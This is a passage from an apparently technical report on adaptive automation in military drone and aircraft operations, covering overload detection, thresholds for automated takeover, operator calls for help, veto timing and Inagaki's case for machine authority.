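Current sensors may be better suited to detecting incapacity than overload. Closed eyes and a hand that has slipped off the stick are easier to detect than the difference between a busy operator and one who is too busy. A unit that wants to use physiological triggers now could start with incapacity and use events and task models to detect overload.

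### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be right most of the time and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that an operator is overloaded 10% of the time and that software checks for overload every 10 seconds. Its sensitivity is 85%, so it raises an alarm in 85% of the checks when the operator is overloaded. Its specificity is also 85%, so it raises no alarm in 85% of the checks when the operator is not. These figures are illustrative, as are all the others in the rest of this section unless a source is named. In 1,000 checks, the results would be:

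| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overloaded | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Operator not overloaded | 135 | 765 | 900 |

Only 85 of the 220 alarms, about 39%, are true. The operator would get a false alarm every 74 seconds on average. The operator is not overloaded most of the time, so even a small error rate during that time produces many false alarms.

An accuracy of 85% isn't a pessimistic assumption either. Feigh and colleagues cite software that used physiological measures and a task model to predict when people would tolerate an interruption. Its predictions matched people's own reports 78% of the time.

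Increasing the detector's sensitivity would hardly make its alarms more reliable. If it caught 95% of overload, 41% of its alarms would be true. Raising its specificity to 95% instead would make 65% of them true. A buyer should therefore ask how often a detector sounds an alarm when the operator is coping, as well as how much overload it catches.

The system could also wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, 78% of these double alarms would be true. But the system would miss 28% of overloaded periods instead of 15%, and help would come at least 10 seconds later. The errors also won't be fully independent, because a loose sensor or an unusually high pulse is likely to cause the same error twice in a row.

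A third remedy is to use the detector only when overload is likely. If operators are overloaded half the time during drone attacks, 85% of alarms during attacks will be true with the same sensor. This is a strong reason to combine a critical event with a measurement of the operator. For the same reason, a detector may do well in a demanding test scenario and badly on a quiet patrol.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

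Whether a 39% chance of overload justifies a takeover depends on how much good a correct takeover would do and how much harm a mistaken one would cause. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives a rule for such choices, which Eric Horvitz applied in 1999 to an email assistant called LookOut. The assistant estimated from each message a person opened how likely that person was to want to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

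The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the operator wants the takeover, *G* the gain from a wanted takeover and *C* the cost of an unwanted one, both compared with doing nothing. Then:

expected utility of taking over = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Taking over is better than doing nothing when this is positive, which happens when *p* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*).

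If a wanted takeover adds 60 to utility and an unwanted one subtracts 40, the threshold is 40 / (60 + 40), or 40%. Assume for now that operators want the takeover whenever they are overloaded. After an alarm from the detector above, *p* is 0.386, just below the threshold, and the expected utility of taking over is 0.386 × 60 − 0.614 × 40, or about −1.4. The agent should therefore not take over.

The agent can also ask the operator before taking over. Horvitz observes that a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but that asking before a wanted action is usually worth less than just acting. Suppose that asking gains 45 if the operator wants the takeover and loses 5 if not. The agent should then stay silent when the chance that the operator wants the takeover is below 10%, ask between 10% and 70%, and take over above 70%. At 39% it should ask. Without an alarm, the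 chance of overload is only about 2%, so the agent should stay silent.

These thresholds apply only if the operator can answer. LookOut's users were reading email, and if they ignored a question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A drone operator who most needs help may be too busy to notice the question, which would make asking less valuable. If only a third of overloaded operators answered, the gain from asking might fall from 45 to 15. Asking would then be the best choice only between 25% and about 44%, and the agent should take over above that.

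The thresholds should also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when a person is concentrating hard on something else, which raises the threshold, and that a lack of help does more harm when the person is in a hurry, which lowers it. Suppose a pilot may have blacked out near the ground. If the benefit of a needed takeover is 1,000 and the harm of a needless one is still 40, the threshold is about 4%, so the software should fly the aircraft even if nine out of ten such alarms are false.

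The right threshold also depends on what the agent switches on. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. When software recommended or ranked the choices, wrong advice made people's decisions much less accurate. When the software only listed possible pairings with facts such as distances, its errors did not have this effect. A false alarm that brings up a table of distances is therefore likely to do less harm than one that brings up a recommendation, so the system can offer the table at a lower threshold.

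An overloaded operator may also not want help. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten experienced or licensed drone operators videos of 6 and 12 delivery drones and asked whether they would rather do each of five jobs themselves or leave it to automation. Their workload ratings did not significantly predict their answers, but their trust in automation did for three of the five jobs. The study was small, the participants only watched, and doubling the number of drones did not significantly raise the workload they reported. But the result supports distinguishing overload from a wish for help. If one in five overloaded operators would rather keep the task, and no operator who isn't overloaded wants to give it up, *p* falls from 39% to 31%.

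Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, raise a more basic objection, aimed at today's proactive AI agents. They argue that mixed-initiative systems in the tradition of Horvitz regulate who should act and when, but only within a task that somebody has already defined. If the definition leaves out something important, an agent can be highly confident and still miss it. At the collapsed bridge, for instance, an agent could be 95% sure that the operator wanted help photographing the rubble when the operator needed to know about the tyre tracks leading upstream. Because the calculation only compares the listed options, a person still has to check whether the list is complete.

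### Separate thresholds for on and off

Once help is on, the system needs a rule for switching it off. If it uses the same threshold to switch help on and off, small fluctuations can make control switch back and forth. Suppose the threshold is 80 on a 100-point workload scale and the readings wander between 77 and 83. Control could change every few seconds, and the operator would have to keep working out who was flying the drone. A heating thermostat avoids a similar problem by using two thresholds. It might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leave it as it is in between.

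Workload needs a wider gap because, as in the earlier routing example, the help itself lowers the reading. If help lowers the reading by 30 points and readings vary by up to 5, handing the task back at a reading of *L* could raise the next reading to as much as *L* + 35. *L* must therefore be less than 45 to keep that reading below the switch-on threshold of 80. The agent would then take over at 80, the reading would drop to about 50, and the agent would keep the task until the mission became less demanding.

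A minimum holding time is simpler. If the agent has to keep any task it takes for at least 30 seconds, control can't switch back and forth rapidly, however noisy the signal is. But the timer must not stop the operator from taking the task back by command, and it doesn't prevent a slower cycle in which control changes every 30 seconds.

A wide gap also has a drawback, since the agent keeps the task longer than necessary, much as Calhoun's first participants got stuck at high levels of automation. Designers must therefore balance the nuisance of an extra handoff against the risk that the operator stops following the task. A narrow gap may be enough for a quick job such as sorting photographs, but the gap should be wider for flying a drone, because the operator has to check its position and heading at each handoff.

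### Recognising a bad setting

Analysts can use exercise logs to check whether the thresholds are wrong. Frequent handoffs are the easiest fault to find. If the agent takes and returns the same task several times in a minute while the mission hasn't changed, the thresholds are too close together or the signal is too noisy. Counting the changes is not enough, since participants in Miller's experiment were less surprised with the tally that produced more changes. Analysts should also check whether a mission event justifies each change.

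Help that arrives after the peak is harder to spot, because the log still contains a takeover for every busy period. Suppose a drone attack lasts 30 seconds and raises workload from 50 to 90. To smooth out noise, the system averages workload over the last 30 seconds and takes over when that average passes 80, which happens 22.5 seconds into the attack. The operator has to handle a handoff near the end of the attack and gets only 7.5 seconds of useful help. Analysts can find this fault by comparing the time of each takeover with that of the peak.

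A 10-second average would cross the same threshold after 7.5 seconds, but it would let through more brief, meaningless spikes. Lowering the threshold would also bring help sooner, but it would cause more false alarms on quiet days. If planners can foresee the attack, it is better to have the drones' appearance trigger the help.

The clearest sign that something is wrong is operators disabling the system. Feigh and colleagues compare a system that misjudges people's needs to a poorly trained assistant who is more hindrance than help. Their example is a pilot with a failed engine who gets routine weather updates instead of the locations of nearby landing sites. An operator who gets a false alarm every 74 seconds has good reason to switch the system off. If commanders order everyone to leave it on, they will lose useful information about the threshold.

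The timing helps to identify why operators disable the system. If they disable it just after it has taken a task they were managing, the switch-on threshold is probably too low. If they do it when the agent keeps a task they want back, the switch-off threshold may be too strict. Some will disable it before the mission starts, perhaps because they distrust the agent or had a bad experience in training, and adjusting the thresholds alone will not change that. These operators can still call for help by command, but they have to recognise the need themselves.

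## When an operator under load should call for help

Calling for help takes attention. It is easy when an operator has plenty of time and little need for help, but an overloaded operator may not have 20 seconds to brief the agent and check that it has started correctly. When automatic assistance is unavailable or the operator has switched it off, getting help in time depends on the operator calling at the right moment.

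### Why a useful aid can go unused

An operator can be right to leave an aid switched off even when it works well. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) analysed an experiment in which five people, each working alone, flew a simulated scout helicopter while typing commands to four other helicopters. They scored points by delivering cargo and engaging enemy craft. When a pilot stopped flying to type, the scout coasted to a stop. An autopilot could keep it moving, but at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and with higher fuel use. The experimenters expected the pilots to switch the autopilot on before typing and to fly by hand the rest of the time.

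None of the five pilots switched the autopilot on specifically to type. Two used it almost all the time, one hardly ever used it, and two switched back and forth for reasons unrelated to typing. Switching it on took 5 to 10 seconds because the pilot had to mark a destination on the map, while typing a message took only 5 to 15 seconds. Some messages were also urgent, and delaying them made the pilot more likely to lose one of the other helicopters for the rest of the session.

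Kirlik then calculated which way of using the autopilot would earn the most points. His model has six factors: how well the pilot flies compared with the autopilot, how long the autopilot takes to switch on and to switch off, how long typing lasts and how often it is needed, and the penalty for each second of delay. The table below uses a simplified version of his calculation. The pilot types for 10 seconds after every 40 seconds of flying, and earns 1.4 points a second flying by hand and 1 point a second on autopilot. Switching the autopilot off takes one second.

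| Use of the autopilot | Points per second if delay is free | Points per second if each second of delay costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only while typing, 1 second to switch on | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| Only while typing, 8 seconds to switch on | 1.12 | 0.44 |

If setting up the autopilot takes one second, the experimenters' plan works best. If it takes eight seconds, which is close to the actual setup time, the plan is no better than ignoring the autopilot, and it is much worse when messages are urgent. Kirlik's full model gives the same result, with switching to the autopilot helping only if setup takes a second or less when delay does this much harm.

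The model shows that the pilots may have been right, but not that they reasoned this way. Kirlik could not measure the harm caused by delay in the experiment, and the sample was small, with only five young men from a university. The calculation still helps designers by showing that an agent that takes eight seconds to brief may be useless for ten-second jobs, even if it does them well.

### What overloaded operators drop

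An operator who can't keep up and doesn't call for help will end up neglecting something. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, including students and military personnel, each supervise four simulated drones striking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13, some only seconds apart. Together, they destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones.

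Some overloaded participants concentrated on fewer drones and ignored the rest, while others tried to control all four and missed most of their deadlines. Cummings and Mitchell give an example of each. A participant who handled two drones at a time missed three targets. Another, who tried to control all four, missed six, routed a drone through a threat area and left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. He eventually sent two drones home, but by then the mission had largely failed.

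Cummings and Mitchell conclude that concentrating on a few vehicles for a short time works better than dividing attention among them all. The evidence is weak, because the participants who chose to concentrate may have been more capable. But the advice is sensible, and a unit can make it easier to follow by agreeing beforehand what to drop first. In the bridge mission, that should be ground robot C, which can safely stand still, rather than drone A, which the operator is flying by hand. The first time an operator notices they are skipping a job is also a good time to call for help.

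### When a call pays for itself

A simple calculation can help to time the call. Suppose, for illustration, that briefing the agent and checking its work at the start takes the operator 20 seconds, after which the agent saves 8 seconds of work in every minute. The operator therefore recovers the 20 seconds in 20 / 8 = 2.5 minutes. If every second is equally valuable, an operator whose job will end sooner than that should finish it alone.

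The operator also needs 20 free seconds to make the call. With 40 seconds of work in each minute, the call fits within one minute. With 55 seconds of work, only 5 seconds are free, so the call takes four minutes. That probably underestimates the time, because the operator would have to brief the agent in four short pieces and remember each time where they had stopped.

When more than 60 seconds of work arrive each minute, the operator has no free time and can call only by letting other work wait. At 64 seconds a minute, about 21 seconds of work pile up during the call. The agent then reduces the load to 56 seconds a minute, which leaves the operator 4 seconds a minute to catch up, and the backlog clears 5 minutes and 40 seconds after the call starts. Without the call, the operator would fall another 4 seconds behind every minute. Calling is better in the long run, but for nearly three minutes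 it leaves the operator further behind than not calling.

When tasks demand more than 68 seconds of work a minute, an operator has to drop a task even with the agent's help. At 70 seconds, for example, the operator falls behind by 2 seconds a minute with help and 10 seconds without it.

Unreliable help takes longer to pay back:

payback in minutes = seconds to brief and check ÷ (seconds saved per minute − seconds spent on corrections per minute)

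If the agent makes an error every two minutes and each takes 6 seconds to find and correct, the net saving falls from 8 to 5 seconds a minute and the break-even time rises to 4 minutes. With an error every minute, the break-even time rises to 10 minutes. If corrections take 8 seconds a minute, the call never breaks even. The formula also leaves out the harm from errors the operator misses, which may matter far more than the lost time.

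### Calling before a predictable peak

In practice, a second matters more when the operator is busy. An operator with 40 seconds of work a minute can call for help in the 20 free seconds and save time later, when it is short. An early call can therefore be worthwhile even if the busy period lasts only a minute.

Suppose a convoy will take six minutes to pass through a village, raising the operator's workload from 40 to 64 seconds of work per minute. The table shows how far behind the operator would be at different times during those six minutes.

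| When the operator calls | After 1 minute | After 3 minutes | After 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes before the village | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| On entering the village | 19 s | 11 s | 0 s |
| Never | 4 s | 12 s | 24 s |

If the operator calls late, the backlog peaks just as the convoy enters the village, when the operator most needs to look around. Operators should therefore call for help in the last quiet period before a foreseeable busy one, such as a river crossing or a landing.

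Forecasts can also do harm. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, software highlighted coming periods of heavy work and suggested moving a strike time to relieve them. In the busier sessions, participants with this software scored lower than those with any other version, including one with only a text table. They spent too much effort asking for delays, and treated a bottleneck forecast for 10 or 15 minutes ahead as no less likely than one in the next five. Only three people used each version, so the result needs repeating. Still, it is a good reason to limit early calls to peaks with a known time or place, and to call once and then return to the current task.

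The advice doesn't work for surprise attacks. In the earlier convoy example, a drone arrived 100 seconds after it came into view. If the operator spends 20 of those seconds on a call, the agent can save only about 11 seconds in the remaining 80, so the operator loses 9 seconds overall. To break even before the drone arrives, the call would have to take no more than about 12 seconds.

Doing most of the briefing before the mission makes it quicker to call for help. If the operator needs only 3 seconds to call a rehearsed play and check that it has started, the play saves that much time in less than half a minute. The unit could also leave help switched on wherever an attack is likely, but the operator would then have to supervise the agent for hours and might gradually lose track of the task. If an attack leaves no time even for a 3-second order, the help has to start automatically.

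### How many vehicles leave time for a call

The amount of free time depends largely on how many vehicles the operator supervises. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the usual way to estimate the limit. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on it at each visit, including the time needed to work out what it is doing. The number of robots one person can supervise, called the fan-out, is then:

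fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

With the earlier figures of 90 and 15 seconds, the fan-out is 105 / 15, or seven. But an operator with seven such robots is always busy and can never make a 20-second call. With five robots, the operator has 30 seconds free in every 105. A unit that wants its operators to call for help should therefore give them fewer robots than the fan-out.

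Neglect time and interaction time both depend on more than the robot itself. Olsen and Goodrich note that neglect time gets shorter as obstacles become denser, and that operators who distrust a robot return to it sooner. Interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. Neglect time can also be a misleading measure of quality, since driving a robot more slowly may increase it without getting more work done.

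*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time the operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. If the operator in the example trusts each robot for only 45 seconds instead of 90, the fan-out falls from seven to four, although the robots are just as capable. An operator who trusts each robot for 150 seconds may leave one stuck for a minute.

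Robots also have to wait while the operator is busy elsewhere. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates must include these waits, which could cause the whole system to fail. If a robot waits 15 seconds before each 15-second visit, counting the wait as part of the interaction again lowers the estimate from seven robots to four.

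By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the maximum team size is always equal to or higher than the fan-out. That result comes from mathematics and simulation, while Perkins and colleagues studied people, so the lower numbers are safer for planning. In the simulations, the robots also surveyed an area much faster when the operator served them in a better order than first come, first served.

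All these estimates rest on assumptions that fail in combat. An attack can shorten neglect time, lengthen interaction time and make every vehicle need attention at once. If neglect time falls from 90 to 30 seconds and interaction time rises from 15 to 20, the fan-out drops from 7 to 2.5. An operator who was comfortably supervising five vehicles can then manage only two. Average times from a quiet exercise are therefore a poor guide to how many vehicles an operator can supervise under attack.

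### Workload in DARPA's swarm exercises

One person has nevertheless commanded far more than seven vehicles in DARPA's OFFSET programme, which tested large swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system that let a single operator command more than 150 vehicles in the last field exercise. If an operator attended to 100 vehicles in turn for 15 seconds each, each vehicle would have to run alone for almost 25 minutes, longer than many of the drones' batteries lasted.

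The commanders avoided this limit by giving orders to groups. Software then chose suitable vehicles, planned their routes and brought drones back when their batteries ran low. In an Oregon State University account, researcher Julie Adams compares a swarm commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* reports the workload of two commanders from another OFFSET team at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They mostly took turns, each using a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the swarm. Every five seconds, an algorithm used heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise to estimate workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload.

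Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, reached that level, but the share was much higher in some periods. On the day of a demonstration for visitors, the commander had to launch 91 vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. During the 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest continuous overload in any shift came the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to give orders through a failing communications system.

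Much of the extra work came from problems the automation could not solve, so help that works only when everything is going well is unavailable when it is most needed. Loading a prepared mission plan took little effort, but both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles increased their workload. One described feeling "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose. In one shift he had to pick out simulated drones from among real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

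In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town and worked at the same time. The researchers measured only one of them, whose workload stayed in the normal range. He said that sharing the job had reduced his workload, but his colleague reported an increase because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing. Calling in another person thus adds communication work, much as briefing an agent does.

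The commanders may also not have known when they were overloaded. Between 10:30 and 10:43 on the demonstration day, the algorithm's workload estimate rose from 52 to 61 while the commander's own rating fell from 46 to 39. The algorithm may have been wrong, though, because stress and tiredness can also raise heart rate and breathing rate, and the researchers think this made the physical part of the estimate too high.

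Visual workload is a bigger gap in the data because the headset had no eye tracker. The researchers instead used an average value from a model of one person supervising one drone. Commanding a swarm through a headset is largely visual work, so the true workload peaks may have been higher. Both commanders had been on the project team since 2017, and a new operator would probably find the job harder.

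The 3% figure supports the claim that a trained person can command a large swarm, but not that the person will always have time to ask for help. *GURU* (2026), which cites these results, emphasises that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. It recommends that people set the mission's purpose and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft manage their own movement. This would remove much routine work but leave people to handle exceptions, which is often when the Fort Campbell commanders were busiest.

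### When the operator doesn't call

If the operator doesn't call, the system can offer help in steps, starting with the least intrusive. Bundeswehr University Munich's *Military Rotorcraft Associate* project develops such help for helicopter crews and tests it with German military pilots in a simulator. In earlier experiments there, one member of a two-person crew flew a transport helicopter while the other, the commander, planned the mission and assigned tasks to several unmanned aircraft.

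The researchers built an "associate", an agent that acts as a restrained third crew member. It holds a model of the crew's tasks and of the mental demands each one makes. From gaze, button presses and other inputs, it infers what each person is doing, and compares this with the mission plan. A neglected task, a predicted workload peak or a sudden event such as a new threat can trigger help, which has three levels:

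1. **Directing attention.** If nobody is working on the problem but the crew has the capacity to deal with it, a message appears and the display highlights the relevant objects.
2. **Simplifying the task.** If the extra work would overload the crew, the associate offers a solution that they can accept with one button, or raises the level of automation.
3. **Taking over.** If the crew can't cope and the risk is high, the associate does the task itself and announces this aloud.

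Starting with a message limits the harm from false alarms, which are common with overload detectors. The associate can also respond to a particular neglected task without relying on a general workload score.

In one mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy with the take-off and with finding his position on the map, and hadn't done the checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate completed it for him. The pilot rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for support and 5 for clarity.

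The researchers reviewed 45 interventions with the crews, who felt supported in 84% of cases and found 87% of the interventions useful. They judged the type of help appropriate in 93% of cases and the timing in 78%. The associate took over too much work in 11% of cases and did too little in 14%. The researchers also credit the associate with saving the simulated helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown.

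These results show that experienced pilots can accept an agent that steps in without being asked. They don't show how much safer it made the missions, because no comparison group flew without it. The pilots clearly understood what type of help they were getting in only 78% of cases. That is a serious weakness at the third level, where a misunderstanding could leave the crew unsure who was doing a task.

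A related experiment tested a planning agent with eight German military helicopter pilots, who averaged about 3,900 flight hours. Seven had retired from military flying. They formed four crews, trained for two days and then flew five missions each, lasting 46 minutes on average. Each mission included a landing in hostile territory, an unexpected threat and a mid-flight change of objective. The agent had three modes. In silent mode it only corrected errors, in incremental mode it proposed one step at a time, and in extensive mode it proposed several steps at once, for more than one aircraft.

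The pilots wanted more help when they had less time. While planning on the ground, they ignored or rejected every incremental proposal. When a threat appeared in flight, they accepted 13 of 18 proposed reroutes. When the objective changed, the agent usually offered an extensive plan, and the pilots accepted it in 90% of cases. They rated these larger proposals as helpful, though some were hard to understand, especially those about a part of the map that was off screen.

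This pattern supports stepwise help. It also fits the calculation of whether help saves more effort than it takes, because accepting a proposal with one button takes little effort. But a busy pilot may accept a plan without checking it, so high acceptance doesn't prove that the plans were good. The comparison also mixes workload with the type of problem, because each level mostly appeared in a different situation.

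Another simulator experiment suggests an earlier trigger for help. Pilots flew a low-level attack mission and also sorted target pictures from unmanned aircraft. They changed how they worked before their performance seriously declined. An agent that recognised such changes could offer help while the pilot still had time to answer, but it would have to distinguish an overloaded pilot from one who had sensibly decided to leave something for later.

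### Calling for help under fire

None of these experiments measured operators in real combat. At Fort Campbell, the enemies were coded tags that the robots could read, and the commander's stress rating was highest just before the demonstration for visitors. The Munich pilots faced simulated threats. Participants in the OFFSET exercises did not expect to be shot, though cold, long shifts and failing equipment made the exercises more realistic than most laboratory work.

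We therefore don't know how long a call for help takes under fire, or how often an operator in danger would notice the need for one. Fear might make some people hand over too much and others cling to a familiar task. Until better measurements exist, a unit should allow more time for a call than its operators need in training, and plan to call earlier.

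## Assigning decisions that leave no time for consent

An operator who has no time to call for help also has no time to approve an action, so designers often let the agent act unless the operator objects. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* lists this and asking permission as two ways to avoid taking decision authority away from the operator. But a veto preserves the operator's authority only if the operator has enough time to use it and enough information to know when to. Otherwise the agent decides, even if the pre-mission agreement gives the decision to the operator.

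### Testing whether a veto is real

Suppose an air-defence system detects an incoming object and will fire on it in 40 seconds, which is the last moment to act. The operator needs 12 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to assess the track and 5 to respond. These figures are illustrative. The review takes 37 seconds, so the operator has 3 seconds to spare. In general:

spare time = time until the last moment to act − time to notice, assess and respond − time spent on other tracks

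Now suppose a second track appears at the same moment, with the same deadline, and needs 25 seconds of review. The two reviews would take 62 seconds, but the operator has only 40. When the operator finishes with the first track, 3 seconds remain for the second, and the system fires on it without review. Starting with the second track would leave too little time for the first. If the agent ranks the tracks, it influences which one a person reviews.

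Three seconds is a thin margin even for one track, because 37 seconds is only an average. If review times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, about 31% of reviews will take longer than 40 seconds. The operator would need a 47-second window to finish 95% of them in time. A unit should plan with the slower times from its exercises, preferably from operators who were tired and had other work to do. It should also count any delay before the operator's command reaches the launcher, since a 4-second delay would use up the whole margin.

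The operator also needs evidence that could justify a veto, which might come from a flight plan, a radio call or a second sensor. If the screen shows only the agent's label for the track, another 20 seconds won't help. One way to test whether the operator can use the veto is to label a few friendly aircraft as hostile in an exercise and count how many of the simulated attacks on them the operator stops in time.

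Deciding whether to veto takes effort, even when the operator lets the system act. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. The procedure took the least time on average at level 6, where the system acts unless the operator vetoes. But the operator's workload was lowest at level 7, where the system acts and then informs the operator.

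If a veto fails the test, the unit can try to gain time by detecting objects farther away, shortening the assessment or giving the second track to another operator. In civil aviation, airline pilots have enough time to act on a warning of a mid-air collision. According to Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, the warning system advises them to climb or descend when the aircraft are 15 to 35 seconds from their closest point. Pilots should respond within 5 seconds, so the system can leave the manoeuvre to them. If a military unit has no such margin, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the weapon system fires on a track that nobody has reviewed.

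### Inagaki's case for giving a machine authority

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, has argued since the 1990s that a machine should sometimes have final authority. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), he rejected the principle that a person must always be in control. His later work applies the argument to aircraft takeoffs.

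Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. If the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should abort the takeoff. At or above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to slow down. A burst tyre or a bird strike can cause similar symptoms, and the alert itself may be false.

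Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert, weighting harms by their probabilities as in Horvitz's rule. He proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

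A simplified version of the calculation, with invented figures, shows why. Here the computer aborts the takeoff after every alert below V1.

| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| *q*: chance that the alert is true | 90% | 90% |
| *m*: chance that the pilot fails to abort in time after a real failure | 2% | 20% |
| *f*: chance that the pilot aborts after a false alert | 20% | 50% |
| *L*: loss from failing to abort in time | 10 | 100 |
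| *C*: loss from a needless abort | 5 | 20 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.28 | 19 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.5 | 2 |

The expected loss is *qmL* + (1 − *q*)*fC* if the pilot decides and (1 − *q*)*C* if the computer does. Automatic action is therefore better when:

*qmL* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*C*

The left side is the harm from real failures that the pilot would handle too late, and the right side is the harm from false alerts that the pilot would have recognised. As the aircraft speeds up, the left side grows quickly because the pilot has less time and runway.

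The result depends on how reliable the alert is and how much harm a false one causes. With the other figures for an aircraft almost at V1, the computer should decide only if more than a third of alerts are true. If a needless abort did as much harm as a missed one, that threshold would rise to 71%. Air defence is closer to the second case, because shooting down a friendly aircraft can be as bad as letting a missile through.

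The calculation also assumes that somebody knows these probabilities, that the computer carries out its decision correctly, and that pilots don't become less careful because the computer is there. Pilots' error rates are especially hard to measure for emergencies that most of them will never experience.

An "engine failure" message means "abort" below V1 and "go" above it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki therefore proposed displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. His analysis showed that pilots would need this kind of support to keep authority at all times. But in experiments he ran with Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

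### Warning a person or acting for them

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, extend the argument to cars. When the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind it does nothing, the computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Either way, it must detect the danger and the driver's failure to respond, but a warning works only if the driver then reacts in time.

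For example, if the computer succeeds at each of its two steps 98% of the time, automatic braking prevents about 96% of these accidents (0.98 × 0.98). If drivers respond to 90% of warnings, warning them instead prevents about 86%. A warning prevents none if the driver has fainted. The formula assumes that the computer's two kinds of error are independent and that the brakes work when the computer applies them.

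Automatic braking produces as many false alarms as warnings do, but needless braking does more harm because another car may hit the driver's car from behind. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting as long as possible to collect evidence. This favors automatic braking, since a driver may be unable to respond to such a late warning.

In a driving simulator, drivers accepted a system that braked when they had failed to, but were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, even though blocking it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may tolerate a machine that does what they have neglected, but resist one that stops them from doing what they intend. They propose letting the person override the machine, for example by steering harder against a stiffened wheel.

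An override has to be unambiguous. In 1994 an Airbus pilot approaching Nagoya accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. He pushed the aircraft down while the autopilot pushed it up, each countering the other more strongly, until it stalled and crashed. Inagaki, who describes the accident, also acknowledges that computers fail. If operators must constantly watch for such failures, giving the computer authority may add to their work.

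His answer to the objection that people should stay in charge resembles the pre-mission agreement. The machine may act without an order in an emergency if the operator approved that kind of life-saving action beforehand. Inagaki and colleagues also proposed an extra level of automation between 6 and 7, at which the machine announces an action and then takes it, with no veto period. This is more honest than giving an operator 3 seconds to veto, because everyone knows in advance that the machine will decide.

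### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies a fighter away from the ground when the pilot doesn't. It entered service first on the F-16, then on the F-35 in 2019.

Pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground when they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. A 2021 Air Force Research Laboratory article gives the same share of deaths but puts the share of losses at about half, perhaps because it counts other collisions with the ground.

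Auto GCAS predicts whether the aircraft will hit the ground by taking its position from GPS and comparing its projected path with a digital terrain map. It starts a recovery only at the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft out of danger and gives control back.

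Waiting this long is possible because the aircraft can recover quickly. Suppose a jet is diving at an angle of 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. A pull-up at five times the force of gravity would take roughly another 140 metres, ignoring the time needed to roll upright. A pilot who needs 5 seconds to respond would have to be warned 500 metres above the height where the pull-up must begin. Fighter pilots deliberately dive below that warning height, so the warning would often be false and pilots would learn to ignore it. Software can wait until almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose.

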